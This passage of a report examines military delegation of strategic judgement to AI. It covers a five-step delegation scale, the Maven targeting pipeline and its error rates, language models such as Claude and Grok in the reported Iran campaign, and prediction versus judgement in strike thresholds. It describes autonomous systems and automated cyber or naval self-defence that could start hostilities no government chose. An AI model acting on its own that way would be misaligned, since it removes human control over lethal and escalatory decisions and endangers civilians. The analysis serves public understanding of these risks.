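# Delegating military strategic judgement to AI systems: civilian risk and the balance of power between states

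## What does it mean to delegate strategic judgement to an AI system?

Strategic judgement in war means deciding what the war is for, which risks and losses are acceptable, and when to escalate, pause or stop. Political leaders and senior commanders have long relied on staffs and intelligence services to help them make these decisions. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human who decides. Some of these systems include language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text to answer questions, give advice or take actions. A state delegates strategic judgement to an AI system when the system's output settles a strategic choice, either because the system has formal authority to decide or because people approve its output without checking it independently.

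The dispute over bombing Iran's power supply is an example of such a choice. By early April 2026 the United States and Israel had bombed Iran for five weeks, and in December President Donald Trump was weighing another round. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu pushing Trump to approve military op* reports that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted an operation whose widest version would destroy much of Iran's energy and civilian infrastructure. The account comes from New York Times reporter Jonathan Swan, who cited unnamed officials. Swan expected the widest version to kill thousands of civilians and said Washington was also considering narrower options. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* reports that Trump meant to wait until after the new year to decide. Meanwhile, Iran's chief of staff, Ali Abdollahi, threatened to strike energy sites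 and oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked Iranian power plants, gas facilities or refineries.

Military doctrine sorts the decisions in such a campaign into three levels. Tactical decisions determine how to fight a single engagement, including which part of a power station to hit, with what weapon, and at what hour. Operational decisions combine engagements into a campaign, so a theatre commander decides which stations to attack first and how to divide aircraft and munitions among them. Strategic decisions determine whether to attack the power supply at all, what Iran should concede in return, how many civilian deaths and how much retaliation the attacker will accept, and when to stop.

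Finishing a plan at one level does not settle the decision at the level above. On 31 July, CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* described strikes that could begin that weekend, although nobody had made a final decision. But the levels are less separate than the doctrine suggests. Defense News' *US hits military targets on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026) reports that when US forces hit military targets on the island, Iran's main oil-export terminal, Vice President JD Vance said this was not a change of strategy. Iran could still have read strikes there as the start of a campaign against its exports.

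### A scale of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, applies a similar grading to armed forces. At the low end, a system provides options that people can accept or reject. At the high end, it acts without anyone authorising or overseeing it in real time. The table divides this range into five steps, with invented examples in the last column.

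| Step | What the system does | What the person does | In a campaign against Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorts information | Collects, filters and ranks reports | Works out the options and chooses | It flags the power stations that supply missile factories |
| 2. Recommends one option | Puts forward a preferred course | Compares it with alternatives, then accepts or rejects it | It advises striking six stations; the staff has also prepared other plans, including a pause |
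| 3. Offers the only options considered | Draws up the whole list | Picks from the list | It produces three strike plans, and nobody prepares a fourth |
| 4. Acts unless stopped | Starts the action | Watches and can halt it | It launches the next wave when Iran fires, unless an officer cancels |
| 5. Acts alone | Starts and completes the action | Sets the limits beforehand and learns the result afterwards | It answers an Iranian attack with no officer watching |

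Two common phrases describe positions on this scale. With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each action. This covers systems that sort information, recommend actions or draw up the whole list of options, although a person who picks from a machine's list does far less of the thinking than one who uses the machine only for summaries. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can stop it. Neither phrase applies to a system that acts alone.

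How freely a system can act is a separate question from how strategic its decisions are. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming shells has complete freedom for a few seconds, but it serves a purpose that people set in advance. A planning program can determine whether a war widens without ever firing a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) bases a model of command on this distinction. In its vignette, a commander assigns an uncrewed ground vehicle to help save a wounded soldier. The commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the events that the vehicle must report, and leaves local decisions to the vehicle. The commander keeps authority over the mission, even though the vehicle acts without continuous supervision.

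*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, bases the software's permissions on the level of the decision. It has the most freedom in administration, where it compiles logistics and maintenance data. At the operational level it may propose courses of action for the commander to approve. At the tactical level it may only issue alerts and suggestions, and people keep direct control of anything that affects weapons. At the strategic level it may produce analyses and scenarios, but generals and the defence ministry make the decisions. This last limit depends on what counts as a scenario, because three scenarios that all include a wider war are close to a list of options.

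Small automatic actions can also have strategic results. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence. Autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles from two navies could react to each other, or a program could respond to a cyber attack, and start hostilities that no government chose. The second is decision-support systems, which give predictions and recommendations to leaders who still make the final decision. Erskine and Miller forecast that more direct contributions of AI to such decisions are "imminent and inevitable", because these systems are spreading in other fields and states want to keep up with their rivals.

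### When the system writes the list

A person who picks from a list of options doesn't choose what those options have in common. Suppose a president wants Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and an AI planning system gives him three plans: bomb forty power stations, bomb fifteen, or bomb only the refineries. He rejects the first as too bloody and picks the second. He has made a real choice, and the record will show a human decision, but all three plans widen the war. The system never offered him a longer blockade or the option of waiting until January.

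The criteria an AI system uses to compare plans matter as much as the plans it offers. If it compares them by munitions spent and days needed but leaves out hospitals that would lose electricity, the harm to their patients counts for nothing in the comparison, and the president's signature does not correct the omission.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the companies that supply the models. It lists six things that a state must control if a decision is to remain its own:

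- which outputs may inform which actions
- how tasks pass between modules and reviewers
- which version of the model runs
- where the system refuses, or passes a matter up
- what the logs record
- who gives final approval

A human in the loop guarantees only that a person approves the decision. If an outside supplier in effect determines the available options, the state can lack control over a decision that its own officer approves. This argument is conceptual and not based on measurements of any real system, but it shows where someone other than the approving officer can shape the result.

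Human staffs have always narrowed their superiors' choices too, and it would be odd to say that every leader who picks from a staff paper has given away the decision. In the Iran case, though, the options came from people who disagreed. Netanyahu pressed for the widest attack, some of Trump's aides wanted him to finish the job, and Vance argued against another round. A leader in that position can ask one adviser what another left out. Picking from a machine's list becomes delegation when nobody outside the system prepares alternatives, or when there is no time to ask for them.

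Developers are now building such tools for commanders who are short of time. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a project at the US Army Cyber Institute that would let commanders generate and simulate courses of action during live operations, which current command software cannot do. Early experiments showed practical constraints as well as benefits. The project is tactical, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI designs that follow doctrine through the whole planning cycle as largely unexplored. Haste also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a commander with only minutes to choose between machine-made plans may have no practical way to think of another. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies three risks when language models generate or shape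 courses of action: the erosion of human deliberation, unpredictable behaviour, and a drift in outlook caused by biases in the models.

### Why targeting belongs to the subject

Choosing targets looks tactical, but it is harder to separate from strategy once a war is under way. Erskine and Miller distinguish it from the strategic question of whether to go to war. During a war, however, a strategy such as "destroy the missile force and spare the civilian power supply" has no effect until someone turns it into criteria, uses the criteria to list targets, and turns the list into strikes. Software now does part of that work. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform.

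The target list can also influence the strategy. By early April 2026 US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to US Central Command. Digi24's *Iranul și strategia Pentagonului*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico, says that the United States was by then running out of strategically important targets. Unnamed officials told Politico that planners were revising the list to include energy sites that supply both civilians and the armed forces. Until then the campaign had mostly avoided the electricity network and fuel reserves. Pentagon officials disagreed about whether military use made such sites lawful targets, and about where to draw the line on desalination plants, which supply drinking water to soldiers as well as civilians.

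Such a process can lead to an attack on a country's electricity supply without any single approval amounting to a decision to attack it. For example, a system might rank candidate sites by their estimated value to the enemy's army, and an officer might lower the cut-off to keep the list full. If the lower cut-off adds one site for every fifty targets, a campaign of 13,000 targets gains 260 sites, all of which could be power stations, fuel depots and waterworks. Each strike would be documented and approved separately, but Iran would respond to all 260 together, and its civilians would live with the combined effect.

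### Legal and strategic terms

Two bodies of law apply to these decisions. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how wars are fought, and it binds both sides no matter who started the war.

Three duties in the law of war come up whenever AI is used in targeting. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets. A civilian object can become a military target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected civilian loss would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify a target and spare civilians, such as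 checking that information is current, choosing a smaller weapon, warning residents or calling off the strike.

The April debate over Iran's power plants concerned these duties. Trump's aides argued that power plants and bridges were legitimate targets because destroying them could cripple the missile and nuclear programmes, according to The Standard's *Trump aides argue Iranian infrastructure is fair game, WSJ reports*. A White House official added that the loss of power plants could stir civil unrest. Current and former military officials answered that the law does not permit strikes on infrastructure merely to push an enemy into negotiations. i24NEWS's *Trump aides say strikes on Iran's bridges, power plants legitimate targets* credits much the same account to the Washington Post instead of the Wall Street Journal. It also cites the former Army lawyer Geoffrey Corn, in whose view the legality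 of a strike depends on the military circumstances and civilian considerations for each object. A program that marks every power station as a target, or every one as protected, does not apply that test.

Escalation is a move to a more violent or more dangerous level of conflict. Abdollahi threatened to escalate by striking the region's oil terminals in response to strikes on Iranian power plants. His warning was also an attempt at deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker too great. Gulf governments had grounds to believe him, since Iran had already struck gas infrastructure in Qatar and a desalination plant in Kuwait, as i24NEWS notes. Deterrence fails if an adviser, human or machine, persuades a leader that such a threat is empty, whether or not the threat was real.

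Nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other mainly because they fear retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can avoid retaliation by striking first. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who wrote the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI in nuclear command systems could weaken deterrence by reducing confidence in second-strike capability.

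In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. A government may buy faster targeting software purely for defence, but its neighbours see only that it can now strike them sooner. Garcia describes how adversaries then develop similar capabilities to avoid falling behind. A state that expects to lose such a race may be tempted to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

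### Civilians and the balance between states

Delegation may affect both civilians and the balance between states that have advanced military AI and states that lack it, because it can make force easier to use. A state that can strike faster and more cheaply may fight differently, and it may fight more often. Suppose a new system halves the civilian deaths in an average strike, but its owner then carries out three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths rise by half, and the people killed are from states that cannot respond in kind.

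Better information could also prevent wars. In a 2024 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, wrote that a system estimating the odds of success might deter a government from an unwinnable war, or from one fought out of grievance, such as Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. But the same system could show an expansionist state where it could win, and Harper fears an era of "opportunistic warfare". Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, grants that the prospect of success and the probability of escalation seem to be the parts of just-war reasoning best suited to a machine that works with probabilities, but he rejects optimism based on this.

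Both of Harper's outcomes have the same mechanism. An accurate forecast discourages a state from starting wars it would lose and encourages it to start wars it would win, and a large lead in military AI may increase the number it would win. However, software lowers only some of the costs of war. Swan also reported that the United States was running low on certain air-to-air missiles and had taken munitions from other theatres, a shortage that faster targeting would worsen.

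## What do AI systems already do in wartime decisions?

Armed forces use AI most heavily to find and process targets. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a US Department of Defense experiment that began in 2017 by searching drone footage for objects of interest. Google, the original AI contractor, did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and Palantir later took its place. Use of the system has doubled during the Iran war. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Jon Harper, 2026).

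Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven has performed in the war. Public knowledge of the system therefore comes from official demonstrations, army exercises and press accounts, several of which rely on unnamed sources.

### One target's path through Maven

Maven, an AI system the US military uses to engage targets, depends on data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that more than 150 types of sensor feed the system, with sources including satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and social media posts. Operators select which algorithms to run on this material, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Useful data can be missing for mundane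 reasons. When Maven's developers tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, they found that the navy's patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

Computer-vision software then searches the images for anything that resembles military equipment. Developers trained it on at least four million human-labelled images, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. An intelligence analyst has to judge whether a yellow box contains a launcher or, say, a fuel lorry.

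Accuracy figures for this step vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts accuracy at about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings, one week into the first combat trials in the Middle East. Lawfare's review of Manson's book reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when special operators first used it. Both figures could be correct. Suppose a drone passes over 50 vehicles, and the software marks 40 of them along with 60 rocks and sheds. The software has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 60 per cent of its marks are wrong.

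According to a press account from before the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came mostly from deserts, and the software did worse in other terrain. Soldiers told Probasco's team that the algorithms also got worse as the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve them.

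Later versions of Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after the software arrived in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometres would have to discard a thousand false detections. In an NPR interview transcribed by Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson said she had been told that the military can control such errors rather well, and added that this needs continual testing. All of these figures predate the war, so they don't establish how accurate the software was over Iran.

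Once the analyst has confirmed the launcher, Maven displays it with other information about the area. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff previously worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven's display as a common picture of the battlefield built from radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other sources. Commanders who use it depend on the underlying records. If a database still lists the warehouse as a barracks, so will the display. Outdated records are a leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab.

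The launcher then joins a list of candidate targets. Commanders can request lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks the entries by strategic importance. In the exercises Probasco describes, soldiers practise narrowing such lists to lawful, valid targets and setting priorities among them. No one can score a ranking for accuracy as they can a detection, because the right order depends on the commander's aims.

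Maven also identifies the unit best placed to hit the launcher and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Stanley demonstrated this at a Palantir conference in March, where he said a commander could select a strike package by clicking on a screen. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”*, a second-hand account of Washington Post reporting, adds that the software accounts for stockpiles and how well each weapon performed against similar targets, though officials have not confirmed this.

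The proposed strike goes to the chain of command for approval. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. But people may have little time for each decision. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units with Maven will be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per target.

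A targeting team of 20 is realistic. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was known as the most efficient in US history. Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who built or used the system. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so they could show that a small team works quickly, but not how well it tells soldiers from civilians in a city.

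After a person decides to fire, Maven can send that decision directly to the weapon. Analysts then examine the damage and store their assessments in the system. Klare reports that the current version can review these assessments and produce new target lists within minutes, so a launcher that survived could soon be listed again. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. If the assessment of the invented strike recorded a destroyed launcher but left out the people killed in the warehouse, the staff would not learn from their mistake.

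### What a language model adds

Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude, in late 2024. People without specialist training could then use Maven by asking it questions in ordinary language. The government ended its contracts with Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over limits on military use, but it acknowledged in March that Claude was still being used in the war, as AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports.

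Its role there is less certain. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds, which could include summarising reports, but he did not name the tools. The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. Two of them told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, with exact coordinates, and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The same report describes the system analysing the results of strikes. Lyngaas cites CNN sources who also said Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

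The evidence is weakest for AI's use in legal work. According to the Zambian Observer, Maven uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees the option. No official has confirmed that language models drafted legal justifications in this war. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what role AI had played in legal determinations.

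Stanley has also given evidence under oath about Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes his June declaration that Maven's "frontier workflows" had let US forces hit 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. Stanley praised the efficiency Grok had made possible, but he was defending xAI's data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so he had reason to stress its importance. His numbers closely match Cooper's count for the first 100 hours of the war, when Claude was reportedly still part of Maven. The declaration is good evidence that Grok now runs in Maven, but it doesn't show which model helped with which strikes.

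### How much of the Iran campaign involved Maven

Reported figures for the campaign include 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,500 US strikes in total. Many press reports, including O'Connor's, give the first-day figure, but they disagree about whose strikes it counts. A News attributes the 1,000 strikes to the United States, while The Zambian Observer attributes them to the United States and Israel together. The closest official figure is Cooper's statement, carried by Israel National News, that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours. This is consistent with the first-day figure but does not confirm it. Cooper's predecessor, retired General Michael Kurilla, said that the system he helped build could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, but this is a claim about capacity rather than a count of strikes.

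The figure of 13,500 targets is harder to support. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives it with a link to a Reuters story of 20 March. Eight days after that story, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the campaign, put the total at just over 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The figure with official backing is the White House's count, published on 8 April, of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

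The official totals suggest an average of about 340 targets a day. The pace was faster at first, with about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). Newsmax reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The official flight counts are harder to reconcile. The White House reported over 10,200 air sorties in 38 days, according to Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*, but CENTCOM had already counted more than 11,000 combat flights after 29 days. The two offices may define a flight differently.

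Maven's share of this activity depends on what counts as using it. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley said that US forces used Maven to conduct strike missions against the 13,000 targets, and Hudson writes that it supported almost all of the strikes. Both statements would be true even if officers had found a target years earlier and used Maven only to assign an aircraft to it. Neither gives the number of targets that Maven proposed first or the number of its proposals that officers rejected. The rejection rate would be better evidence of how much officers delegated to Maven than the total number of strikes is.

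### From targets to campaign plans

The US military has used AI for part of its campaign planning since the 1990s, when the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool helped to organise the transport of troops and supplies (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). Stanley said in September that his department was very good at tactical uses of AI but had underestimated how long wars would last, and was not yet good at connecting its supply data to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

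Newer planning tools use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little step-by-step instruction. One is Thunderforge, a project involving the contractor Scale AI. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes the company's plans for it. Agents would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, test the assumptions behind each course of action and attach probabilities to the results. Planners could then update the plan as the battlefield changed, instead of relying on a document that takes two years to write. Tadross and Jonker work for Scale AI, which is selling the system, and they describe most of these functions in the future tense, so their article is not evidence that a commander has used Thunderforge in a war.

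The Department of Defense launched a wider programme, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, with a release titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that the department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the department expects people to keep supervisory roles.

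Official descriptions of Agent Network's maturity conflict. Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but his own office, the CDAO, lists it as development and experimentation. The work covers everything from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the programme still had to undergo testing and operational evaluation. At its launch, therefore, Agent Network had funding and partner commands but was not yet proven.

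AI agents already work in cyber operations. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that his staff were building a workforce of agents to run, defend and attack networks. For now, a person checks all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). But the command reviews which tasks agents could do alone, and it gives them more freedom as they prove reliable. The army also plans to award contracts for agents that detect and respond to intrusions on their own. Erskine and Miller's warning about automated self-defence in cyberspace applies to these agents, because a rival government could mistake an automatic response for a deliberate attack.

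### What other countries have fielded

Israel and Ukraine have both used AI-supported targeting in combat. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help select targets. Their effects on civilians in Gaza are disputed. Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. According to Mishra and colleagues, this revealed Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson and enabled precise long-range strikes. MetaConstellation is American software, so Ukraine's success with it is weak evidence about whether a state can build such a system by itself.

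The documented Chinese example is a research project in which a team at Xi'an Technological University used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. More broadly, China's government aims to modernise its armed forces by 2035 with AI and other advanced technologies, a goal it calls "intelligentization". Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked, which could speed military adoption of such research. This does not establish that Chinese commanders use language models to plan real operations.

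There is even less public evidence on Russia. Mishra and colleagues quote President Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, but their survey of military applications includes no Russian decision-support system. Secrecy may explain the gap. US officials promote Maven at conferences and cite it in court, which makes American systems far easier to study than Russian or Chinese ones.

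### Where these systems fall on the scale of delegation

The table places each system on the five-step scale, from sorting information (step 1) to acting alone (step 5). The placements involve some judgement, because public descriptions rarely mention whether staff also prepare options without the software.

| System | Status | Step | Decisions it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, detection and display | Used in combat | 1 | Tactical |
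| Maven, ranked targets and proposed strikes | Used in combat | 2, or 3 if staff consider nothing else | Tactical and operational |
| Lavender and Gospel (Israel) | Used in combat | 2, or 3 if staff consider nothing else | Tactical |
| MetaConstellation (Ukraine) | Used in combat | 1 | Tactical |
| Army Cyber Command agents | In use, with human checks | 2, with step 4 under consideration for some tasks | Tactical |
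| Agent Network | Launched, with testing still to come | 2 or 3 intended | Tactical and operational |
| Thunderforge | In development | 2 or 3 intended | Operational |
| DeepSeek simulations (China) | Research | None in a known wartime decision | Not applicable |
| Goalkeeper and Whiplash (US) | Early versions of Whiplash tested in Ukraine | 5 possible | Tactical |

Goalkeeper is an attack drone, and Whiplash is a jet ski loaded with explosives. Both use algorithms made by Maven's developers. *Point, click, destroy* reports that either could be sent to find and attack targets on its own. They are the most autonomous systems in the table, but people would still choose their missions.

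As far as is publicly known, people rather than AI have made the strategic choices in the Iran war. Trump ordered the campaign, and his advisers and Netanyahu argued over whether to attack the power supply. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems do not assess whether more strikes would bring victory.

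That question became pressing in July, when Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted the target list. O'Connor cites Axios for this, which relied on unnamed sources. Software could have refilled the list within minutes if someone had widened the criteria, for example to include more of the energy sites that planners had considered in April. Choosing whether to widen the criteria, negotiate or stop was a strategic decision. AI may still have influenced the papers that leaders read before such decisions. Gungor reports that users on one Pentagon network use AI to process about 1.5 billion words a day, for purposes that include military planning. The Pentagon has not disclosed how much of that text reaches decision-makers.

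## Can a machine supply judgement as well as prediction?

Maven's software estimates facts, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. A president considering an attack on a country's power supply needs estimates like these, but he must also decide how many civilian deaths the attack is worth, which no sensor can measure. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, base their account of military AI on this difference. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and they argue that this raises the value of the good data and clear human judgement that prediction needs to be useful.

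The reasoning comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because they use the two together. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information about the present (is this building a barracks?) or the future (will Iran retaliate?). Judgement is the "specification of payoffs", or deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Both a lieutenant at a checkpoint and a president exercise judgement in this sense. Strategic judgement is the part that concerns the war as a whole.

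### Setting the threshold for a strike

A short calculation shows where prediction ends and judgement begins. Suppose software estimates the probability p that a building is a military target. Destroying the building is worth V if it is military and does harm H if it is civilian. An attacker who compares the expected gain with the expected harm strikes when

p · V > (1 − p) · H

Rearranging this gives a threshold, p*, that the probability must exceed:

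p* = H / (V + H)

A cautious commander might count the harm of hitting a civilian building as nine times the value of hitting a military one. With H = 9 and V = 1, the threshold is 0.9. A bolder commander who sets H at 3 has a threshold of 0.75. If the software reports a probability of 0.8, the cautious commander holds fire and the bolder one strikes, although they have the same evidence and trust it equally.

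By the same formula, any threshold implies a ratio of harm to value, so whoever sets the threshold has judged H against V. A contractor that ships its software with a threshold of 0.8 has treated the harm of hitting one civilian building as equal to the value of hitting four military ones, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it.

Better software changes p. If 1,000 buildings each have a 0.8 probability of being military, the cautious commander strikes none of them and the bold one strikes them all, including about 200 civilian buildings. An improved program might sort the same buildings into 800 that are 95 per cent likely to be military and 200 that are only 20 per cent likely. Both commanders would then strike the 800, about 40 of which are civilian. Better prediction here makes the difference in their values matter less, which is a partial exception to Goldfarb and Lindsay's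 claim. But neither commander can learn from the program whether destroying 760 military buildings is a sensible way to get the Strait of Hormuz reopened.

The formula is cruder than the law of war, because it leaves out proportionality and precautions, such as watching a building for another hour.

When a commander can state in advance what to do under which conditions, software can apply that judgement to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to concentrate authority at the top. When the right action depends on local detail, someone has to judge each case, and authority spreads down to junior officers. The table shows which tasks they think suit machines.

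| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and can lead to targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

This is a theory about comparative advantage, presented without a test of how well people and machines perform each task. It also predates current language models, which can discuss goals as well as estimate facts.

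### The military case for delegation

Speed is the most direct military argument for delegating decisions to AI. If two forces are otherwise equal, the one that decides in a minute can act many times before the one that needs an hour. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists a faster tempo among the benefits of AI planning, along with more courses of action and less mental strain on commanders and their staff. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a fear that China's use of AI will speed up decisions beyond human reaction times, so that hesitation becomes a strategic liability.

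The value of speed depends on the decision. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, whereas the question of whether to bomb Iran's energy sites came up in April, July and December. For fast decisions, Filler puts human judgement earlier in the process, when the commander chooses the types of target and sets the limits.

This does not remove the danger of automated self-defence that Erskine and Miller warn about. They cite a scenario from the legal scholar Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles start a war, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot. A human captain would probably recognise the shot as a chance to turn back.

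Advocates of delegation also point to human limits. Harper notes that people can hold and process very little information at once, while a digital adviser could combine battlefield detail with all the rules, case law and scholarship of the law of war. People at war are also tired, frightened and angry, and some want revenge. A leader who has barely slept since an attack on the capital may care more about punishing the enemy than about any war aim. According to Erskine and Miller, the philosopher Vold argues that AI could support such leaders by narrowing and ranking their options, helping them picture a situation and offsetting the effects of emotion and fatigue.

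Software is also more consistent. It applies a threshold of 0.9 every time, while an officer's threshold may shift when they are tired or grieving a friend. Twenty officers judging alone may apply twenty different thresholds without writing them down. Filler adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected.

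He replies that the argument from emotion "mistakes consistency for morality". Machines don't seek revenge, but they don't recognise mercy either. Consistency also spreads mistakes. In his example, an algorithm trained in cities learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile, then flags it in the countryside, where it is ordinary. A program with a bad threshold does damage wherever the army uses it, while the damage from an officer's poor judgement is limited to one sector.

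A leader's anger can still affect the decision even if the machine feels none. Suppose a vengeful leader counts the harm of hitting a civilian building as half the value of hitting a military one. The threshold for striking falls to a one-in-three chance that the building is military, and the software will apply that threshold to every building on the list.

### Refusing a better tool

The strongest moral argument for using AI is that refusing it also harms people. Suppose officers working alone mistakenly hit ten civilian buildings in every hundred strikes, and officers with tested software hit four. A commander who switches the software off accepts six more of these mistakes per hundred strikes. Filler argues that a commander who does this to avoid moral risk may also have "dirty hands", a term in political ethics for the guilt leaders carry when every choice does harm. He still opposes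 handing judgement itself to AI, and he says a simple, predictable system can be better than an advanced one that nobody understands.

The argument that an army has a duty to use a better tool is convincing when somebody has measured how much better the tool is. An army can count errors in target recognition, but nobody can rerun a war to find out whether a system's advice to keep bombing was better than a general's advice to stop. The duty therefore applies much more clearly to identifying a launcher than to choosing a war's aims.

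*Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 essay on business strategy, predicts that companies will adopt AI for strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest. If armed forces do the same, they will delegate the choice of targets first, because they can count targets. Leaders may then mistake the count for a measure of progress in the war.

### Forecasting an enemy attack

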